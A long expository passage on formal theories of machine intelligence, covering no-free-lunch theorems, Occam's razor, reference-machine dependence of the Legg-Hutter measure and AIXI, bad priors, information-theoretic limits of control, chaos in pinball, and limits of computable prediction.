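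Equal weighting is itself ambiguous. If we treat each possible *number* of 1s in the three-bit sequence as equally likely, instead of each sequence, then 000 and 111 get a weight of 1/4 each and the other six get 1/12 each. Repeating the last bit now averages 1.33 correct guesses and switching averages 0.67, so a predictor can do better by learning from the past. Both weightings treat some set of possibilities equally, but all predictors tie only when each sequence is equally likely.

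*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) extended the theorem from search methods to agents and their measured intelligence. Its environments are finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. Each action moves the machine to another state and produces an observation and a reward. Hibbard gave all machines with the same number of states the same weight and included only machines that never return to an earlier state. Under these conditions, every agent's measured intelligence is the same and equals the average of the possible rewards.

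His proof pairs each machine that gives a certain reward for a certain action in a certain state with one that gives a different reward at that point and is otherwise identical. When the agent first reaches that state, its experience has been the same in both machines, so it cannot know which one it faces. The same thing happens in a small version of the L/R game with two rounds, where pressing L or R gives a reward of either 0.5 or 0 in each round. The possible combinations of rewards make 16 environments. Across them, an agent that repeats whatever was rewarded averages a total of 0.5, the same as one that always presses L, because a reward for L in the first round is no evidence that L will be rewarded in the second.

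The ban on repeated states looks artificial, but Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies it, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere. People predict the world by noticing that the present resembles the past without being identical to it. He infers that a useful measure must give more weight to environments where this method works, rather than concluding that intelligence is an illusion. His seems the better conclusion. The theorem shows that any measure of intelligence depends on an assumption about the world, and weighting all environments equally amounts to assuming that there is nothing to learn.

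The AI researcher Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind have publicly disagreed about much the same question. According to Geeky Gadgets' *The AGI Debate That's Currently Dividing Google & Meta*, a second-hand account based on a video, LeCun considers human intelligence specialised because people are good at what they evolved to do, such as social interaction and recognising patterns, but poor at exact computation and at processing huge amounts of data. Hassabis considers intelligence general within practical limits because people can adapt to so many domains. Both accept that no system will solve every problem, and they seem to disagree less about what people can do than about which problems should count. Nobody has an advantage if all conceivable problems count equally, but humans may be very general across problems with some structure to learn, even if evolution fitted them to that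 kind of problem.

### Occam's razor as a reply

Lattimore and Hutter answer the theorem by replacing equal weights with the universal prior. They first show that a learner can then beat chance on average. Suppose a learner sees all but the last few labels in a very long list of 0s and 1s. If all the visible labels are 1, the rule "always 1" keeps at least a fixed share of the prior weight however long the list is, because its program is short. A rule that matches the visible labels and then deviates must specify where it deviates, so its weight shrinks towards zero as the list grows. Guessing 1 therefore beats tossing a coin. With any other visible labels, the learner can at least match a coin, so its average error is below one half. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

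Suppose a learner adopts the simplest rule consistent with the labels it has seen. If the rule that generates the labels takes K bits to describe, and the learner sees the labels of a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of n items, its share of errors on the remaining items is at most roughly 2K/(nθ). For a 100-bit rule, a million items and one label in ten, this bound is 0.2 per cent. The exact bound includes some constants of about 100 to 500 bits each, which could raise it to around 1 per cent.

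Preferring simple rules helps a learner only if its examples are varied enough. Lattimore and Hutter list the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111 and label each with its first bit. A learner that is given only the first eight labels sees eight zeros. The simplest rule that fits them is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings.

Occam's razor is itself an assumption about the world. Lattimore and Hutter admit that it is a bias, but call it universal because it favours no particular style of structured problem. Their learner does well wherever there is some compressible pattern, whatever its kind. Assuming that such patterns exist is much weaker than assuming, say, that all patterns are straight lines. Still, no theorem shows that the world contains them. Our experience suggests that it does, and anyone who doubts this must doubt learning in general, not only Υ.

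Real problems are not all equally likely, but *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) stresses that unequal probabilities alone do not invalidate the theorem for search. Suppose there are three boxes. With probability 0.7 they are all empty, and otherwise a prize is equally likely to be in any one of them. These probabilities are very unequal and favour a simple arrangement, but the order in which we open the boxes still makes no difference. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give exact conditions for such ties. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods tie only if shuffling the values in any of those problems always gives a problem in the same set. Igel and Toussaint consider this unlikely for the classes of problem that matter in practice. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds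 that for functions on the real numbers, the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

Using Occam's razor to weight a test also needs a separate argument. Hibbard notes that the razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, when an agent is trying to explain what it has seen. In Υ the programs are the questions, and longer programs pose harder questions, so one could argue that they should get more weight. But he also points out that short programs are more likely to turn up by chance, and that the weights must eventually shrink anyway as programs get longer.

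### The choice of reference machine

Even if we accept that simple environments should count for more, we still need to choose a language, or reference machine, in which to measure simplicity. In the L/R game, environment A rewards pressing L, B rewards pressing R, and C rewards changing from one to the other. A had a weight of 1/2 and B a weight of 1/4, as if A had the shorter program. But A and B are mirror images, so B could have the shorter program on another reference machine. Swapping their weights changes the scores as follows.

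| Agent | A = 1/2, B = 1/4 | A = 1/4, B = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always R | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| L first, then repeat if paid, switch if not | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| R first, then repeat if paid, switch if not | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Toss a coin each round | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

With the new machine, always pressing R now beats always pressing L, and starting with R beats starting with L. These parts of the ranking depended entirely on the machine. However, both learners still beat both fixed agents, because they respond to what happens.

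The learner that starts with L does at least as well as always-L in all three environments, and better in B and C, so no weighting of these three can put always-L ahead. The R-first learner's lead over always-L, however, depends on the weights. Always-L gets 1 in environment A while the R-first learner gets only 0.5, and always-L wins once A weighs more than twice as much as B and C together.

Hibbard proved that a reference machine can favor any chosen environment this heavily. He builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, giving it a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs a program that begins with a long row of zeros. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, Υ becomes almost purely a chess test. Legg ranked Deep Blue below a program that can only continue rows of identical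 digits, but on this machine Deep Blue would score far higher than that program. Hibbard also notes that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect how agents compare, and discussed limiting the machine's complexity. The usual reassurance is that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which is a good answer for prediction. If an interpreter for one machine takes 100 bits on the other, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by about 35, which hardly matters over an infinite sequence. But 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight in Υ by about 10^30, which can completely change how the agents rank.

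### How a bad prior can trap AIXI

AIXI's prior also depends on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that experience does not always correct a poor choice of machine.

In their main construction, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as always pressing L, and define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives no reward from then on, which they call going to hell. They then mix a new prior, which they call dogmatic, that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the whole of the old prior a combined weight of ε/2, for some small ε. The new prior still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment some weight.

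Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The threatening environment then has ten times the weight of the old prior, or a probability of 10/11. Even if R gave the full reward of 1 whenever the threat was empty, its expected value would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. If AIXI expects an average reward of 0.2 from pressing L, it therefore presses L. Both hypotheses predicted the same result for that press, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at ten to one, and AIXI faces the same choice in the next cycle. It will not try R unless its expected reward from L falls to around 0.1, and until it tries R it cannot discover that the threat was empty.

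This can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. The policy earns 1/3 on average, well above ε, so AIXI sticks to it, even though random guessing would earn 1/2. The trap fails if AIXI cares only about the next reward, because the threat of a bad future then has no effect. Leike and Hutter point out that the same trap works on other Bayesian agents that learn from reward, provided their set of possible environments allows such threats.

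A second bad prior affects an agent with a fixed lifetime. The reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with a secret key before passing them to the environment, and gives every possible key the same weight. Every action is then equally likely to have any given effect, so the agent rates all policies as equally good. The no-free-lunch problem therefore arises again, even though the prior is formally universal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl, a limited version of AIXI, from taking any action.

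These constructions can also give an agent almost any Υ score. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Υ with a different reference machine. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, giving a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. For every computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score very close to the maximum. So AIXI is the upper bound of Υ only when the two share a reference machine.

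One way to try to avoid the problem is to use a standard that needs no weights, such as Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg counted AIXI's Pareto optimality among the strongest results known for a completely general agent. In the L/R game, this standard rules out always-L, because the L-first learner matches or beats it in A, B and C.

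But the set of *all* computable environments also contains an environment D, which pays 1 in the second round if both presses were L, and otherwise nothing. Always-L gets 1 in D. The L-first learner gets nothing for its first press, switches to R, and ends up with 0, so neither agent dominates the other. Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy, and any rival that seems to dominate it, some computable environment rewards the policy for the action on which the two differ and punishes the rival. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including the stupidest, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not set it apart from any other policy.

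Leike and Hutter conclude that no non-trivial, objective optimality result for AIXI remains, and that it is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the reference machine. Hutter invented AIXI, so the conclusion can't be attributed to hostility. They still find that AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, though it may never learn how much it would have received by acting differently.

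### Natural machines, more data and better exploration

The dogmatic machine looks contrived, but no one has managed to define a class of simple or natural reference machines that would exclude it. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight each machine by how easily other machines can simulate it, but found that no set of weights reproduces itself under this rule. One could instead require that a machine and some standard machine each have a short interpreter for the other, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine.

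The requirement is also less strict than it sounds. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 takes only four extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, ε and the favoured policy. The interpreter is long if the policy is complicated, but "do nothing" and "always press L" take very few bits to describe. A limit on complexity might therefore let through machines rigged in favour of a trivial policy, though it would exclude those rigged in favour of an elaborate one.

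Symmetry can remove some of the arbitrariness. If mirror-image environments must have equal weights, A and B get 3/8 each. The two fixed agents then tie at 0.375 and the two learners tie at 0.6875, so the differences that depended on the machine disappear, while the learners still rank above the fixed agents. Leike and Hutter mention a related idea from Legg and Veness, who choose a symmetric prior under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. Hibbard would go further and describe environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, with upper and lower limits on program length, so that they resemble the physical world. That is sensible for a practical test, but it gives up on a measure that is independent of the world we live in. Hibbard accepts this. He thinks any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we form by using our minds in that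 world.

Another common reply, that data eventually outweigh the prior, holds for a predictor but can fail for an agent. Suppose we start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a fair coin over a double-headed one, and the coin is double-headed. Each head doubles the odds of the double-headed coin. After ten heads the two hypotheses are about even, and after twenty the odds are about 1,000 to 1 the other way. A predictor with a bad prior recovers like this because the data arrive whatever it predicts. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, and in the dogmatic case it never takes the actions that would settle the question.

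The agent would escape the trap if something made it deviate just once, because a single press of R followed by any reward above zero would show that the threat was empty. This suggests adding deliberate exploration, which brings with it a standard of success defined without the reference machine. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible from its current situation shrinks to zero over time. The strong form requires this of the gap itself, while the weak form requires it only of the gap's average over time, which allows occasional lapses.

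AIXI fails to meet even the weak form, as Laurent Orseau showed in 2010. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added bursts of exploration, meets it whatever the reference machine. No deterministic agent can meet the strong form, but Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent called Inq that meets it by acting partly at random. Catt places Thompson sampling between the two forms, as optimal "in mean". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors, crediting Leike and colleagues, who studied it in 2016. A Thompson sampler picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior in the example, it has a 1 in 11 chance at each draw of picking a hypothesis without the threat. If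 R really is better, the sampler will sooner or later press R and find this out.

Asymptotic optimality is therefore objective in a way that Υ is not, but it concerns only what happens eventually. An agent that masters the L/R game in 20 rounds and one that needs 20 billion both pass, though we would hardly call them equally intelligent. It also doesn't rank the agents that pass. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can satisfy the weak form by walking into a trap, since the best policy inside a trap is easy to find, however little reward it earns. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. Catt reports a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, since some of the mistakes it makes while exploring are irreversible.

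Υ can rank any two agents after any length of time, but the ranking depends on the choice of machine. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on that choice, but it ranks hardly any agents. The choice matters less in some environments where no mistake is permanent. If an agent can always return to any earlier state, the environment's rules depend only on its current state, and the agent looks further and further ahead over time, then even an ordinary Bayesian agent becomes asymptotically optimal in the strong sense. In these environments, the choice of prior affects how fast the agent learns, but not how well it eventually performs.

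### Can one measure software apart from its interpreter?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees Leike and Hutter's result as a consequence of a wider mistake, that of treating software as a mind that merely inhabits hardware. He calls this "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, and different machines can turn the same program into different behaviour. Bennett writes the agent's software as f₁, the interpreter as f₂ and the world as f₃. Only the whole combination, f₃(f₂(f₁)), succeeds or fails, so a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone depends on f₂ and is therefore subjective.

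In the L/R game, a program that always outputs "L" scores 0.5 if the wiring is normal. If someone swaps the wires, the same program presses R and scores 0.25. The score therefore depends on the wiring as well as the program.

Bennett is right about programs, but the example weakens Υ less than it may seem. Legg and Hutter score a rule for choosing actions, not a piece of code, and the wires help determine which rule the whole device follows. The swapped device is therefore an always-R agent, and an examiner who scores the whole device need not separate software from hardware. This reply does not extend to the machine that sets the weights of the environments, and that part of Bennett's argument comes from Leike and Hutter.

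Bennett proposes describing the agent's mind, body and environment as one system. He fixes a finite vocabulary of statements that can be true or false of that system, which he calls an abstraction layer. A task consists of possible inputs and the outputs that count as correct. Among the policies that fit the examples seen so far, he prefers the "weakest", meaning the one that excludes the fewest possibilities, whereas Solomonoff would prefer the one with the shortest program. The number of possibilities a policy allows does not depend on how it is written down, so he hopes to avoid depending on a choice of programming language. He argues that no other preference lets an agent learn more efficiently from examples, and that this sets an objective upper bound on intelligent behaviour.

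The proof assumes that all tasks in the chosen vocabulary are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other weighting would build a preference for some goals into the environment. But equal weighting was the doubtful premise in the no-free-lunch argument, and the three-bit sequences showed that its consequences depend on what one counts. Bennett counts tasks, so equal weighting favours weak policies, which exclude less and therefore fit more tasks. The count depends on the vocabulary, and Bennett states his upper bound for a fixed abstraction layer. The bound is thus objective once someone has fixed the vocabulary, much as Υ is once someone has fixed the reference machine.

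## Limits set by missing information

For a given reference machine, Υ has a maximum value. Legg writes that this value bounds the intelligence of all future machines, "no matter how powerful their hardware and algorithms might be". A version of AIXI reaches this maximum. Even with unlimited computing power, it falls short of a perfect score because it starts without knowing which environment it is in and loses reward while it finds out.

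### The highest possible score

In the L/R game, environment A (with a weight of 1/2) gives a reward of 0.5 for every L, B (1/4) gives 0.5 for every R, and C (1/8) gives 1 for changing buttons. The best agent in the earlier table scored 0.75, and no agent can score higher. Suppose an agent presses L first. If it gets a reward, it must be in A, where a second L brings its total to 1. If it gets nothing, it is in B or C, and R is the best second press in both. These choices give a score of 0.75. By the same reasoning, an agent that presses R first can score at most 0.625, and one that tosses a coin for its first press can at best score between the two.

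An agent that knew its environment from the start would earn 1 in all three environments and score 0.875. The best uninformed agent scores 0.125 less, entirely because it wastes its first press in B. That press loses it 0.5, and B has a weight of one quarter. The comparison also helps to judge weaker agents. Always-L scores 0.5, which is 0.375 below the informed agent. Ignorance accounts for 0.125 of this gap and poor play for the other 0.25.

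No agent can score higher than AIXI on the full measure, Υ, because AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the weights that Υ uses.

This bound is weaker than Legg's phrase may suggest, because it applies only to the total score. A machine whose designers already know a lot about our world could do much better here than AIXI, which starts without that knowledge. The bound also changes with the reference machine. If A and B have weights of 3/8 each, the maximum falls to 0.6875 while the informed agent still gets 0.875, so the missing information lowers the score by more.

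### What ignorance costs a predictor

Solomonoff's bound limits his method's total squared error, relative to a forecaster who already knows the source μ, to (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ). It therefore also limits the error due to not knowing the source. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347 over infinitely many predictions, plus or minus a constant that depends on the reference machine.

Legg sets out the main step of the proof. Let ξ be the universal prior and let x run over all strings of n bits. The total error over the first n predictions then satisfies

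$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t \le \frac{1}{2} \sum_{x} \mu(x) \ln \frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

The right-hand side is half the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the data and the probability the predictor gave them. Since the universal prior gives any data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times their true probability, this logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2. This limit does not depend on the number of predictions, n, so it holds even for infinitely many.

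This result sets an upper limit on the errors of one particular predictor, but a simple case shows that missing information also sets a lower limit for every predictor that lacks it. Suppose a source sends a 1,000-bit message chosen by tossing a fair coin, and then sends zeros forever. A predictor without the message can do no better than to give each of its bits a probability of 1/2. A predictor with the message gives the correct bit a probability of 1, so the squared difference between their predictions is 1/4 per bit, or 250 in total. Most such sources take about 1,000 bits to describe, so the total for Solomonoff's method is at most about 347, and no method without the message can have a total below 250 on average.

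Learning is this easy because a forecast has no effect on what comes next. In his course slides, Hutter gives the example of someone who must choose each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses bring no loss in the sun and a loss of 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 1/8. A person who chooses badly still sees the weather and faces the same prospects the next day as someone who chose well, so it is enough to minimise the expected loss one day at a time. Hutter notes that this works only if the decision doesn't influence the environment, and that he is ignoring the butterfly effect.

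### When a mistake cannot be undone

Hutter's "heaven and hell" environment removes that condition. An agent must open one of two unmarked doors and cannot go back. Behind one door it will receive plentiful rewards forever, and behind the other it will never receive any.

An agent that knows the environment opens the door to heaven. If the doors' contents are swapped, the same agent reaches hell, so no agent can be sure of heaven in both versions. An agent that opens the left door with probability p reaches heaven with probability p in one version and 1 − p in the other, which averages one half whatever p is. The agent lacks a single bit of information. An extra bit in the description of the source raises Solomonoff's limit on a predictor's total error by about 0.35, but without its missing bit this agent loses, on average, half of all the reward it could ever have had. It learns the bit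 only after opening a door, when it is too late to use it.

The dogmatic prior in the previous section also involved a threat of hell, but that threat was empty, and a better prior would have freed the agent. In the two-door problem, no prior does well in both versions.

An agent can need many attempts to find a reward, even when every mistake is reversible. Legg describes a row of N buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses it, while the others do nothing. With 1,024 buttons, specifying the right one takes 10 bits. The agent can only try them one by one, and will press about 512 wrong buttons on average before it finds the reward. A predictor facing a 10-bit source has a total squared error of at most 3.5. Each additional bit adds a fixed amount to the predictor's limit but doubles the number of buttons the agent has to try. Legg stresses that this is true of any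 general agent and is not a flaw in AIXI.

The search takes so long because a failed press rules out only one button. If each failure also lit an arrow pointing towards the right button, the agent could rule out half the remaining buttons with each press and would need only about 10 presses. How much ignorance slows the agent therefore depends on how much the environment reveals after each action, as well as on how much the agent doesn't know.

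Legg concludes that we can expect a general agent to match the informed agent only in classes of environments where some single agent could learn to do so. Hutter proved that in any such class, a Bayesian agent whose prior covers exactly that class will also learn to perform optimally. The theorem does not show how long this takes, and Legg calls the lack of results on learning speed a significant weakness of the theory.

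Real choices are rarely as blind as one between unmarked doors. People keep away from cliff edges without having fallen off one, and most know which mushrooms to avoid or whom to ask. Evolution and other people's experience supplied this information, sometimes only after many deaths. An agent that has no such source cannot make up for the missing information by thinking harder about the doors.

### Observing in order to control

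An agent that doesn't know its situation in advance can often observe it and respond. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, described a limit on how well this can work, which he called the law of requisite variety. For example, a dial has stopped at random at one of eight positions, and a controller has to bring it to zero but can only leave it alone or give it a half turn. The controller must use the same response for at least four of the eight positions, and those four will end up in four different places. Even with a perfect view of the dial, it cannot reduce the eight possibilities to fewer than four. In general, if a single response never brings two different disturbances to the same outcome, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

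Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit in 2000 that concerns what the controller observes. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely positions and zero when the position is certain. They then compared a controller that acts without looking, called open-loop, with one that looks first, called closed-loop. Let X be the state of the system and C the setting that the controller chooses. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The theorem limits the entropy that a controller can remove:

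$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

Each bit that the controller observes can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed blindly. Suppose the controller of the dial can now turn it by any amount, but its sensor reports only whether the dial is in the upper or the lower half. Turning the dial without using the sensor leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty. With the sensor, the controller can give a half turn whenever the dial is in the upper half, which leaves four possible positions, or 2 bits. The one bit it observed has removed one bit of uncertainty, and more computing could not remove more with the same reading. For this dial, Ashby's limit follows from the same inequality, since a choice between two responses can carry at most one bit.

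A controller may also get less than a bit of control from each bit it observes. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely and the sensor is right nine times in ten, the sensor provides 0.53 bits of information. A controller that flips the state whenever the sensor reads 1 removes exactly that much uncertainty about the state. If the state is already 0 nine times in ten, the same sensor provides 0.21 bits, but the same rule removes no uncertainty, because the state afterward is still 1 in a tenth of cases.

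The open-loop term also matters because some actions need no information. A spring that returns the dial to zero from any position removes 3 bits without any measurement of the dial, though it dissipates heat.

Touchette and Lloyd later stated this term more carefully in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, and a small example shows why this was necessary. A marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One lever moves a marble from cup 2 to cup 1 and has no effect if it is in another cup. The other moves a marble from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, or from cup 2 to cup 4. If the controller pulls either lever blindly, the marble ends up in cup 1 half the time and in cups 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. But if the controller first observes whether the marble is in cups 1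 and 2 or in cups 3 and 4, it can choose the lever that puts the marble in cup 1 for certain. That one bit of information lets it remove all 2 bits of uncertainty, 1.5 more than it could by acting blindly.

The theorem still holds because its open-loop term is the most uncertainty a blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution. For the levers this is 1 bit, which the first lever removes if the marble is equally likely to be in cup 1 or cup 2. The limit is then 1 + 1 = 2 bits, exactly what the controller achieved. Observation can also make the controller's existing actions more effective, so the popular summary, that a bit of observation adds at most a bit of control, is slightly too simple.

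Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that low entropy is necessary for success but not sufficient. A dial that always ends up at five has no entropy, but is no use to someone who wants it at zero. The theorem is relevant to intelligence because it places no restriction on how the controller uses its sensor reading to choose an action, so a genius faces the same limit as a thermostat with the same sensor and the same available actions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a counterpart for repeated actions, and work that uses information theory to derive limits on how steadily a living cell can control the numbers of its molecules.

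### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so an agent that can measure only to a certain precision soon can no longer predict what will happen. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how soon this happens in a simple game. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, to show that some skills have a ceiling for any intelligence.

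His pinball table has three round disks at the corners of a triangle, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Suppose we know the ball's direction and speed exactly, but its path may be off to one side by a tiny distance d. On a curved disk, this shifts the point of impact by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has travelled the 5 cm to the next disk, its path is off by at least

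$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. At that point we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents us from starting with a much smaller error, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed and direction less certain.

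Heninger's assumptions mostly favour the predictor, since a real table has friction, imperfect disks and a launcher far less accurate than the width of an atom. With a starting error of a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction fails after about four bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four more bounces. More computing power adds none, because the geometry is easy to calculate and the prediction is limited by the precision of the measurement.

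The same limit applies to the strongest mind that anyone could build. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines superintelligence as having arbitrarily large computing power and memory while still being subject to the laws of physics. The limit covers only exact predictions. AI Impacts notes elsewhere that one can often still predict something about a chaotic system, such as its statistics. A good forecaster might know how many bounces the ball usually makes without knowing where it will go this time.

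### Avoiding or changing what one cannot predict

Heninger goes further and argues that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without prediction, but his own account of professional pinball players counts against this. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so the ball rarely goes near the chaotic part of the table.

In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter calls the step from unpredictable bounces to limited skill a non sequitur and gives an example with two actions. One action leads to an environment that is unpredictable even one step ahead, and the other gives the maximum reward. The best agent always takes the second action and never needs to learn anything about the chaos. Another commenter repeats a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, although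 the only source given is a tweet. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter similarly suggests asking a capable system for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, since humans couldn't plan either if unpredictable systems made effective planning impossible. Someone arguing that a superintelligence could do little more than we can would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and nobody has.

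An agent can also intervene while the chaos unfolds, and Touchette and Lloyd's theorem explains why controlling a system may be far easier than predicting it. A fivefold growth in error adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty per bounce. Predicting 12 bounces requires all 28 bits of precision before the ball moves, and no instrument can supply many more, but an agent that can nudge the ball after every bounce needs only about 2.3 new bits each time. It could in principle keep the error within a millimetre forever by measuring the ball's path to about a fifth of a millimetre, two million times the width of an atom.

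Touchette and Lloyd tested this kind of control in a simulation of the logistic map, a formula that turns each number x into the next by calculating rx(1 − x). With r at 3.7825, the sequence jumps irregularly between 0 and 1. At step 50 they switched on a controller that adjusted r slightly whenever x came near 0.7355, and x then stayed close to that value. When they switched the controller off at step 150, the irregular motion returned at once. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends the approach to systems with very many variables and applies it to reducing drag in a turbulent flow by acting on the fluid at the wall.

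Some chaotic systems can even be controlled without being observed. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although the pendulum otherwise swings chaotically. In the theorem's terms, the vibration, like the spring on the dial, is an open-loop action that reduces entropy without any information.

The objection therefore refutes Heninger's conclusion about skill, but not his calculation. Each way around the limit also requires something besides intelligence. Feedback needs a sensor that is fast and precise enough, and an actuator that can reach the ball in time. A pinball player has only the flippers, and can't touch the ball while it is among the disks. Avoiding the chaos requires a good alternative, such as the ramp, and not every table has one. A farmer who has to set a harvest date a month in advance can't control the weather, and forecasters can't predict it more than about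 two weeks ahead. A cleverer farmer could still estimate the odds better, or plant a crop that tolerates rain.

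## Limits on what any computer program can predict

No computer program can learn to predict every sequence that a fixed rule generates with no randomness, even if the program sees each earlier bit without error and has as much time and memory as it needs. This limit is separate from the measurement problem in weather forecasting, where forecasters cannot predict far ahead because they cannot measure the atmosphere precisely enough.

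In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) worked out how severe this restriction is. He revised the results for his 2008 thesis, in a chapter on why practical methods fell so far short of Solomonoff induction. General-purpose predictors existed. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, for example, compresses data by spotting repeated passages, and it also works as a predictor because predictable data takes little space to store. But such methods find some kinds of pattern and miss others. Methods that use only the shortest description of the data can also take exponentially longer to learn than Solomonoff's mixture of all descriptions. Legg asked whether a computable method could be very general and still simple.

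In his set-up, a sequence is an endless row of 0s and 1s that some program could print. A predictor is a program that takes any finite row of bits and always returns a guess at the next one. It *learns* a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. That point may come after a trillion bits, and nobody has to know when it does.

### The opposite sequence

For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a computable sequence on which it guesses every bit wrong. Another program can generate that sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far and printing the opposite of its guess. For example, one simple predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit. The first bit is therefore 1, which makes the predictor guess 1 next, so the second bit is 0. Continuing this way produces the sequence 101010...

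The sequence 101010... is easy for a predictor that always guesses a change from the last bit. If its first guess is 0, the sequence that contradicts all its guesses is 111111..., which a predictor that repeats the last bit gets right from the second bit on. A third predictor could combine the two by counting each rule's errors and copying the rule with fewer, preferring "repeat" in a tie. The sequence that contradicts all its guesses is 10011001..., which repeats the block 1001 forever. Each simple rule is right about half the time on this sequence, but the combined predictor always copies the one that is about to be wrong.

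Legg notes that these elementary results were already well known, and that the statistician Philip Dawid had made a similar point about statistical forecasting in 1985. Letting the predictor toss coins doesn't help much, because a program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and print that one. The predictor then does no better than random guessing.

Solomonoff induction can learn every computable sequence because no program can run it, and so no program can print the opposite of its predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the same idea to prove that the universal prior is not computable. If it were, a program could print, at each step, a bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. After t bits, the prior would have given the sequence so far a probability of at most 2^(−t).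 But if the program is 100 bits long, the prior must always give its output a probability of at least 2^(−100). These two bounds contradict each other after 101 bits. Any method that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable, so a cleverer definition could not remove this problem.

### Learning every simple sequence

A more modest aim is to learn every sequence up to a certain Kolmogorov complexity. This looks promising because simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros.

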